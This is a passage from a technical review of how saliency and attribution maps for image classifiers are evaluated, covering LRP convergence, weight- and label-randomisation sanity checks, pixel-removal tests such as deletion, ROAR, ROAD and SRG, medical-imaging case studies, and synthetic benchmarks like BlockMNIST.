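| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 4 | (0.5749, 0.4251) | (0.5668, 0.4332) | 0.0081 |

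After one layer, the two maps rank the units in opposite orders. After two layers they agree on the order, and each further layer multiplies the remaining difference by 0.3. The total stays at exactly 1, so a conservation check would not detect the problem.

The columns move closer together because each new column is a weighted average of the old ones. With negative entries, the new columns are no longer weighted averages and can move apart. The columns of [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] also add up to one, but the maps differ by 2 in each entry after one layer, and the difference doubles with every further layer. Negative entries are why the z-rule and the plain gradient do not converge.

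A real network has a limited number of layers, so the theorem alone does not establish how far its maps converge. Sixt and colleagues simulated the process with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in a 16-layer network, and the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow the process down because filters at distant positions share no inputs. Relevance converges within each position first, and across the image only as the filters overlap.

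### Cat maps and dog maps

To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues used 200 ImageNet images and two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. For each image, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the z-plus maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

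They also traced where the information about the class disappears. They started with two random vectors at a late layer instead of a logit, passed both back, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the starting vector no longer affects the pattern. They called this measure cosine similarity convergence and computed it for five random vectors per image. Every modified propagation method except the z-rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although a variant of LRP that weights negative contributions heavily converged less on VGG-16 and had noisier maps. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the z-plus rule was above 0.999999.

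PatternAttribution was among the methods that converged, although its maps had stayed stable under every input shift that Kindermans and colleagues tested. A map can be stable under harmless changes partly because much of the network does not affect it.

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as an answer to saturation, passes back differences from a reference input. It keeps positive and negative relevance apart but lets each feed the other. For units whose activation is above its reference value, the positive part is

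r⁺(lower) = W⁺ᵀ r⁺(upper) + W⁻ᵀ r⁻(upper)

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. A negative weight turns negative relevance into positive relevance, so the two streams keep altering each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed the second term and its counterpart in the negative stream, each stream became a separate chain, and DeepLIFT converged like the others.

A common remedy is to combine rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a composite method that uses the z-rule or a close relative in the fully connected layers near the output and the separated rules in the convolutional layers. They found that it distinguished classes better and placed more relevance on the marked object. Sixt and colleagues accept that it increases class sensitivity but argue that the convergence remains. In VGG-16, changing the class could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but could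 not change which details stood out within them. In ResNet-50, the class had little effect even on whole regions, because the last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few overlapping filters cover everything.

Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few users had noticed. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so users can easily blame the network for a strange one. The usual test images also contain only one class of object, and a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain.

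### Relevance in vision transformers

Transformers add operations for which the original rules were not designed. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable relevance. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each token by their own mean and spread, so multiplying them all by α has almost no effect on its output. If f(αx) = f(x) for every positive α, differentiating at α = 1 gives

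Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

Gradient times input then distributes a total of zero, however large the logit is. *XAI for Transformers* addresses this with conservative propagation, which treats the normalisation statistics and the attention weights as constants. Relevance flows only through the values, the numbers that attention mixes, so whatever determined the attention weights receives no relevance. *AttnLRP* (2024) therefore sends relevance through the attention weights as well, and divides it equally between any two quantities that are multiplied together.

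This equal division makes the map depend on the order of the arithmetic. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the example 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 · 3) · 4, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 · (3 · 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any one of the three numbers to zero removes the full 24. They found that the maps for two small attention networks for handwritten digits disagreed in the same way, although the networks computed the same function. In a language model, conservative propagation matched the effect of removing one word at a time better than AttnLRP did.

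Attribution maps can also omit the position information that a transformer adds to its tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) passes relevance back through this information too. Maps built only from the relevance assigned to position did as well as AttnLRP's maps in image perturbation tests, and they covered whole objects rather than a few patches.

Many newer vision transformers merge tokens into a coarser grid as depth increases. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended the existing rules to five such networks by using raw gradients wherever no rule existed. The relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times the correct total. The maps still located the object well, because a map that adds up to zero still has a highest pixel. The paper's own method sorts the operations into four types, each with a rule that conserves relevance, and kept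 the totals within bounds in every family of attention network tested.

Conservation gives a map's values a defined meaning, but it does not make the map specific to a class. The z-plus rule, which HiLRP uses where tokens merge, conserves relevance perfectly but loses information about the class. Class specificity therefore needs a separate check, which is to compare the maps for two classes.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

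Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for any attribution method in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, they replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the new map with the original. In one version they started at the output and worked down, randomising one more layer or block at a time until no trained weights remained. In another they randomised a single layer and left the rest intact. They tested Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet that they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks for MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

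The label test involved training a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. The network does no better than guessing on new images, because nothing in an image predicts a shuffled label. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not reflect the relation between images and labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
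|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, digit still highlighted |

Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets every negative value to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Multiplying its map by a Grad-CAM map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which also failed. The rank-one theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because setting negative values to zero makes the backward pass non-linear. Adebayo et al. and Sixt et al. both cite earlier theoretical work that found Guided Backpropagation tends to reconstruct the image instead of explaining the decision.

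Adebayo and colleagues overstated the failure because a bug in their code kept the maps identical even when early layers were random. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the bug, but in their own tests the Guided Backpropagation map still did not change when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, which computes the logits.

The result for gradient times input and integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, pixels ranked similarly before and after randomisation, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline comes from multiplying by the image. Black pixels have the value 0, so their attribution is always zero, and even a random gradient leaves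 a picture of an MNIST digit. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) likewise found that this multiplication adds the input's structure to the map regardless of the weights.

The architecture can also produce an outline in the map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The map therefore resembles the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no training or classifier.

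### Confounding by the task

A map may also stay the same when the decision changes because it is right in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. The map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network may well do so too, since the network has nothing else to respond to. ImageNet photographs raise the same concern, because many of them show one centred object.

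In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both the images and what the trained network learns. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of training over several tasks t to which the same image could belong:

effect on the map of x = Σₜ P(t | x) · [map(x; trained on t) − map(x; random)]

They then designed tasks in which the correct map differs from a picture of the whole object. In one, a network had to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle, and one network learned to identify the digit and a second the addition. The third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the espresso's group of classes determined the label. In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed clearly between the random and the trained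 network. In the tasks with several objects, they highlighted the object that determined the label, as the plain gradient did.

These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the trained weights, but they do not show that it depends on the last layer or on the class. Training on a new task can change every layer, including the early ones that Guided Backpropagation reflects. The baboon was also never a possible answer, so the experiment could not show whether computing the map for a different class would have changed it.

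### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between tests: Guided Backpropagation and LRP do poorly after randomisation but beat several gradient methods when researchers hide parts of the image. They traced part of the conflict to the measure of similarity. For two maps A and B, the SSIM contains the factor

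(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 score about 0.5, while two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero and score about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them to pass.

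Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers changes less than one might expect. They proved that if one group of activations is at least K times as large as another, and the next layer has random weights centred on zero, the small activations rarely contribute more than the large ones. When both groups have the same number of activations and K = 10, the probability of this is at most about 3 per cent. A region that strongly activates the trained lower layers will therefore probably still dominate the output, even though the output is now meaningless. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and still showed grass and the surface of a lake as unimportant.

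In networks with skip connections, randomising a layer may hardly change the output. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were strongly correlated, because the skip connection carried the signal past that layer. The LRP map also stayed nearly the same, as a faithful map should when the output barely changes.

They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank methods by the size of that effect. They also suggest randomising from the bottom up, which removes the strong activations that otherwise survive.

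### What a pass or a failure establishes

A map that stays the same after layers are randomised counts against the method only if the network's output has changed. In that case, the map cannot explain what the randomised layers contribute to the decision. Partial similarity is weaker evidence, because the lower layers still emphasise the same regions. Comparing the maps of two classes in an intact network avoids this problem. Shared evidence cannot explain near-identical maps for randomly chosen classes across 200 images, though it could justify similar maps for two dog breeds that the network recognises from the same patch of fur.

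Passing shows only that something in the map depends on the weights, so Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient. Researchers can also modify a failing method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient times input and LRP by using the gradients of all the logits to make the labels compete for each pixel. This resembles explaining the margin, so the change may well be an improvement, but passing alone does not prove it.

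Later versions of the parameter test address some of these problems. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, researchers now randomise layers from the top down or the bottom up, and stabilise the maps by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test in both directions and on single layers. In both directions, its maps lost their structure after the first randomised layer.

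*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and measures the change in the map as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map that reverses its sign counts as unchanged. It also runs a second test, which shuffles the image's pixels and which a map passes if it changes. Even an edge detector would pass this second test, so passing it is no evidence that a map depends on the classifier.

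A method that scores well on other tests still needs the parameter test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) splits a ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights whose difference equals the original, then applies LRP to the pair. On VGG-16, the method scored 0.871 on a test of whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object, compared with 0.680 for the better of two ordinary LRP variants. Its maps were also much more stable under small changes to the image than those of integrated gradients. Neither test measures whether a map depends on the last layers. The theorem on non-negative matrices is a reason to check this, because the method uses non-negative weights.

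## Testing a map by removing pixels

The most direct test of a map's faithfulness is to hide the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Randomising the weights can show that a map depends on the network, but not that its ranking matches the pixels' real effect. Removal tests measure that effect, but their results depend on the order of removal, the size of each step, what replaces the missing pixels and which output the tester records.

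### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Compute the map and sort the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the first group with a fill, such as black, grey or the average colour of the dataset.
3. Run the network and record the probability of the class it originally chose.
4. Repeat with the next group until nothing of the image is left, then average the recorded probabilities.

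With n groups, the score is

deletion = (1/(n + 1)) · Σ p(image without its top s groups), summed over s = 0, …, n

The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. *Poly-CAM* (2022) credits the formal version to Petsiuk and colleagues. It used 224 steps of 224 pixels each, enough to cover a standard input. Some studies stop much earlier. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions limits of 3.6, 30 and 50 per cent of the pixels.

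If both tests use the same fill, insertion produces the same images as deleting the lowest-ranked groups first, but in the opposite order. For example, restoring the top ten groups gives the same image as removing all the others.

The saturating function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) shows why the order matters. In this example, x₁ and x₂ are both 1, removed inputs are replaced with zero, and a third input, x₃, doesn't affect the output.

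| Ranking, highest first | Output during deletion | Deletion score | Output during insertion | Insertion score | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Deletion gives the same score whether the irrelevant input x₃ is ranked first or between the two sufficient inputs. Insertion separates those two rankings, but it gives the same score whether x₃ is ranked between the sufficient inputs or below both. To do well on deletion, a map must rank every copy of the evidence near the top, whereas insertion requires only one copy there.

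The result also depends on how pixels are grouped into patches. If x₁ and x₂ are in the same patch, removing that patch reduces the output to 0. If x₁ shares a patch with x₃ instead, removing the patch doesn't change the output, because x₂ is still there.

*EvalAttAI* (2023) reports this kind of conflict in practice and suggests that the two tests may not measure the same thing. Methods that did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa. In the small example, the tests disagree even though every removal is exact, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either test has gone wrong.

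### Masked images differ from training images

A photograph with half its pixels replaced by grey is unlike any image the network was trained on. The output may fall for that reason alone, whichever pixels are replaced.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images masked the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on masked images.

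Removing scattered pixels may lower a network's score for reasons other than the information lost. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random noise as one of the maps in a deletion test and attributed the falling scores to both the loss of information and the isolation of the remaining pixels. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients lowered the score by far the fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which occlusion and LRP avoided.

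The fill can also push the network towards a particular class. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes masked images that trigger the class "checkerboard". It also reports that, of two networks with the same architecture, the one trained with elaborate image alterations still recognised heavily masked images, while the standard one did not. A person therefore cannot tell by looking at a masked image whether it is a fair test for a given network.

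### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They mask the pixels the map ranks highest in every training and test image, train a new network from scratch on the masked images and measure its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from masked images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information, and a good map should cause a steep fall.

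An initial check used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. The worst possible ranking put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when inputs were removed in this order, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

On three collections of photographs, and at every fraction of pixels removed, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. They were no better than an edge detector. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of 15 noisy maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The study required 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each.

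The more serious drawback is that ROAR tests what a new network can learn, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose that a classifier uses only x₁, although x₂ always equals x₁. A faithful map ranks x₁ first. When x₁ is removed, the new network learns to use x₂ instead, so accuracy does not fall and the map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone, so they measure it at several levels of removal.

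Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the opposite error is also possible. In their example, two inputs are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. One map ranks the first input higher and another ranks the second higher, and each correctly reflects the model it explains. After the top-ranked input is removed, a retrained network is 50 per cent accurate with the first map and 100 per cent accurate with the second. A fixed map that always ranks the first input higher contains no information about either model, yet it lowers accuracy to 50 per cent in both cases, which is the best possible score.

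Something similar happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps and compared the ROAR scores before and after. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet Gaussian blur improved the score, by lowering the retrained accuracy, in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred maps produce compact masks, which remove more structure. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71.0 per cent after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.2 per cent when the missing half was a single random rectangle. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad score well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects. A later variant, DiffROAR, compares retraining on the top-ranked pixels with retraining on the bottom-ranked ones.

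### Filling in from neighbouring pixels

Retraining also means that the new network can learn the class from the shape of the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map puts the mask over the object, so the new network can get the answer from the position of the grey patch. To measure this effect, they trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with the masks of one method, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

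They describe the leak in terms of mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(filled image; class) = I(filled image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | filled image)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third can offset the second, but is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the image, as with a constant grey fill.

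The ROAD ("remove and debias") method makes it harder for a network to detect which pixels were removed. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour. Where neighbours are missing too, the equations depend on each other, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little random noise to keep the network from detecting the averaging pattern.

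With a fixed fill and no retraining, removing the most salient pixels first and removing the least salient first gave rankings of eight map methods with a correlation of 0.01. The neighbour fill raised the correlation to 0.58. With this fill, retraining also made little difference to the rankings (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Dropping retraining cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33, and meant that the test applied to the original network, which made the decision.

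With the neighbour fill, the test still favours blurry maps. Song and colleagues found that Gaussian blur improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can produce a more realistic fill. In Blücher and colleagues' tests, this kept the network's predictions more stable than any other fill. However, it requires a lot of computation, and the generated patch may contain evidence for another class.

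### Removing in both orders

Another remedy leaves the fill alone and combines the two orders of removal. Let M be the average probability when the most salient regions go first, L the average when the least salient go first, and R the average for a random order. Blücher and colleagues define the symmetric relevance gain as

SRG = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

The random average R measures how much damage the masking does regardless of the map, and it cancels out in SRG. Each order is unreliable alone because R limits how far a map can beat random. If the fill ruins most images, R is close to 0, and even a perfect map can hardly do better than random when the most salient regions are removed first. If the fill does little harm, R is close to 1, and a map can hardly do better than random when the least salient regions are removed first. When insertion and deletion use the same fill, SRG is insertion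 minus deletion, which separates all three rankings in the table above.

Blücher and colleagues tested SRG by ranking the same map methods on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, covering every combination of five fills, four region sizes and two networks. Removing the most salient regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least salient first produced 23. SRG produced seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

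This consistency is useful because a researcher could otherwise choose the set-up in which a favoured method wins. But results from 40 set-ups can agree and still share a bias, and subtraction removes only damage that affects both orders equally. SRG also needs twice as many runs, and its single total doesn't show whether a map is good at finding the important regions or the unimportant ones.

### Counting changed decisions

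ROAR and ROAD measure accuracy, but deletion, insertion and SRG record a probability, which can fall a long way without changing the decision. Logits are even less suitable, because a term shared by every logit can fall without affecting the decision. In *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues therefore counted how many pixels they had to remove before the predicted class changed. With a good map, the class changes after few removals if the most salient pixels go first, and after many if the least salient go first.

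The test used VGG-16 and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. When pixels were removed at random, the network's decision changed after about 20 per cent were gone. When the pixels a map ranked as most important were removed first, the decision changed after about 12 to 14 per cent for gradient maps and Grad-CAM, and about 10 per cent for DeepMaps, the paper's own method. When the least important pixels were removed first, DeepMaps allowed the removal of 60 per cent of the image on average before the decision changed. Standard tests often stop at 10 per cent, so they miss much of what can be removed without changing the decision.

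Counting decisions leaves the confound in place, as Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues point out, because an unnatural image can change a decision as well as lower a score. A switch to "checkerboard" also counts as much as a switch to a similar breed of dog. As a partial remedy, they repeated the test with maps the same method had produced for five other images. A random map does no better than its borrowed counterparts. The gradient map of the right image needed about 10 percentage points fewer removals than the borrowed ones, and DeepMaps needed almost 20 fewer. This comparison also shows when a method always highlights the centre of the picture.

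### How much the fill matters in a breast scan

Vision transformers allow a patch to be removed more cleanly, without substitute pixels, by leaving its token out of the attention computation. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared this attention masking with three fills on breast MRI scans. Their transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and they tested its maps on 116 samples. The table shows deletion scores for three methods and a random ranking. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradient-weighted attention across layers, while HiResCAM is similar to Grad-CAM but does not average the gradients.

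| Method | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, HiResCAM did slightly worse than random, and no method was clearly better than random. With attention masking, all three did much better than random. The black value lay outside the range of any scan in the test set, so blacking out any part of the image probably did about the same damage.

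The top-scoring method also depended on the test. Grad-CAM led on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), but Gradient Attention Rollout led on deletion over the first 30 per cent of removals (0.110 against 0.117). These gaps are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the data support treating the two as the leading methods but don't establish which is better. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, and the study covers one task and one architecture.

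Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes made a larger difference. When Poolpol and colleagues did this, the deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from information about the class. Comparing a class-specific map with one that ignores the class, such as a plain attention map, partly measures the effect of that information.

### Bad map, hard image or different evidence

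A removal test can also help explain why a map misses the object. In mammograms, dense tissue can hide a cancer. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) examined 15 classifiers built on three convolutional architectures, using 1,345 mammograms with malignant lesions that radiologists had outlined. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the lesion in 44 per cent of dense breasts and 58 per cent of the others.

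The maps could be at fault, but the lesions might also be harder to see, or the classifiers might use other evidence. Jaheen added a control for each possibility and scored the maps by the ratio of saliency per pixel inside the lesion to saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast, expressed in bits (one bit is a factor of two).

The first control was a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are less conspicuous. The gaps were larger for the attribution methods, at 0.62 bits for integrated gradients, 0.86 for Grad-CAM and 1.27 for occlusion. After correction for multiple comparisons, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger than the control's.

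The second control was a set of networks with random weights. Their maps showed no gap between dense and other breasts, so the gap depends on what the classifiers had learned. The third control tested whether each classifier used the lesion. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, recorded the fall in the malignancy score, and subtracted the average fall from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts.

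A map that misses the lesion in a dense breast may therefore be faithful to a classifier that made little use of the lesion. The removal test is consistent with this, since SRG was above zero in 94 to 99 per cent of the images with the ROAD fill. However, an uninformative map scores zero, so a positive score shows only that a map is better than an uninformative one.

Dense breasts also more often contained calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that all the maps located less well. Adjusting for such differences between the two groups of patients removed 81 per cent of the gap for Grad-CAM, all of it for integrated gradients and about half of it for occlusion. The lower reliance on the lesion remained after adjustment, but that analysis was exploratory, and all the images came from one collection of digitised films.

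### Fifteen methods and nine metrics

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 map methods on three image collections, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Five of its nine metrics measured faithfulness, three measured localisation, and one measured how similar the maps for two different classes were. The table shows four of the metrics for five methods. The row for Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, covers only the ResNet-50.

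| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Peak on the object (high is good) | Similarity between classes (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with signs | 0.254 | 0.244 | 0.678 | 0.484 |
| Gradient without signs | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.670 | 0.562 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |
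| Deconvolution | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.785 | 1.000 |

The first two rows contain the same numbers with and without their signs. Removing the signs made the deletion score slightly worse and the insertion score much better. Deconvolution had a better deletion score on the ResNet-50 than the gradient had across both networks. Its peaks usually fell on the object, but its maps were practically identical for different classes. A map can therefore get a good deletion score without containing anything specific to the decision.

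A good score supports the claim that replacing the highlighted pixels with this fill lowers the probability of this class more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen pixels. If the predicted class also changes, the claim extends to the network's decision. Neither result shows that every highlighted pixel matters, or that the remaining pixels, which may contain a second copy of the evidence, are irrelevant.

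Averaging integrated gradients over 16 images of random noise came first on seven of the nine metrics. It also beat methods that use an image generator to construct the path from baseline to image, which was the comparison Kavak and Wachinger set out to make. Even so, its attributions correlated at only 0.207 with the changes in output from removing random groups of pixels.

Part of its lead over the black baseline may come from the test itself. Kavak and Wachinger filled removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, which for ordinary photographs is much closer to the grey average of the noise images than to black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline describe a change from black, so a test that replaces pixels with grey measures a different change. Blücher and colleagues found that region-based maps scored best when they used the same fill as the test.

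## Testing maps on classifiers whose evidence is known

Removal tests work on any classifier, but their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Researchers can also design the images and the training so that they know in advance which evidence a classifier uses. They can then check whether its maps highlight that evidence.

A person's outline of an object shows where a person would look, so it cannot serve as the right answer when testing a map. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) give the example of a classifier that detects tumours in X-rays. If every training image with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom, the classifier will learn to rely on the cross. A map that highlights the cross is then correct, although a user would probably reject it.

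### Informative evidence and evidence in use

Even when researchers design the images and know which features are informative, they may not know which ones the classifier uses. A feature is informative if it is statistically associated with the class in the data, but the classifier uses it only if changing it changes the output. The classifier may ignore an informative feature when another one carries the same information.

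It may also rely on a feature that is uninformative by itself. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, discuss such features, which statisticians call suppressors. Suppose that the class y is +1 or −1, that n is random noise unrelated to the class, and that an image has two features:

x₁ = y + n, x₂ = n

The classifier x₁ − x₂ equals y, so it is always right. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the class, but the classifier needs it to remove the noise from x₁. In a photograph, a translucent watermark that covers part of a dog could play the same role.

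Whether a map should highlight x₂ depends on the map's purpose. Clark and colleagues argue that maps can help find faults in a model only if the maps respond to informative features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) instead defines the right answer as the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned a spurious correlation. Faithfulness follows this definition, so a faithful map of x₁ − x₂ highlights both features.

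### What gradients rank highest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient maps, which is that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. They began with ordinary image collections and a variant of ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. For each image, they ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two copies of the dataset. One kept only the top k per cent of pixels in each image, the other kept only the bottom k per cent, and both set all other pixels to zero. Finally, they trained a new network on each copy and compared the two:

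DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% kept − accuracy with the bottom k% kept

A positive score supports the assumption, and a random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for the task than those with the smallest.

The tests covered ordinarily trained networks and adversarially trained ones, meaning networks trained on images altered slightly to increase their error. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the table have two hidden layers and no convolutions.

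| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive at every k below 100% | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST | MLP | No better than random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly consistent with the assumption |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly consistent with the assumption |

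ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. On all four collections, training against larger alterations moved the score further from zero.

The negative scores come from DiffROAR, which, like ROAR, tests a retrained network rather than the original one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption conclusively without knowing which features the model uses, so they built a dataset for which they knew those features.

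### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. Their vertical order is random in each image. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square figure of straight and slanted lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class.

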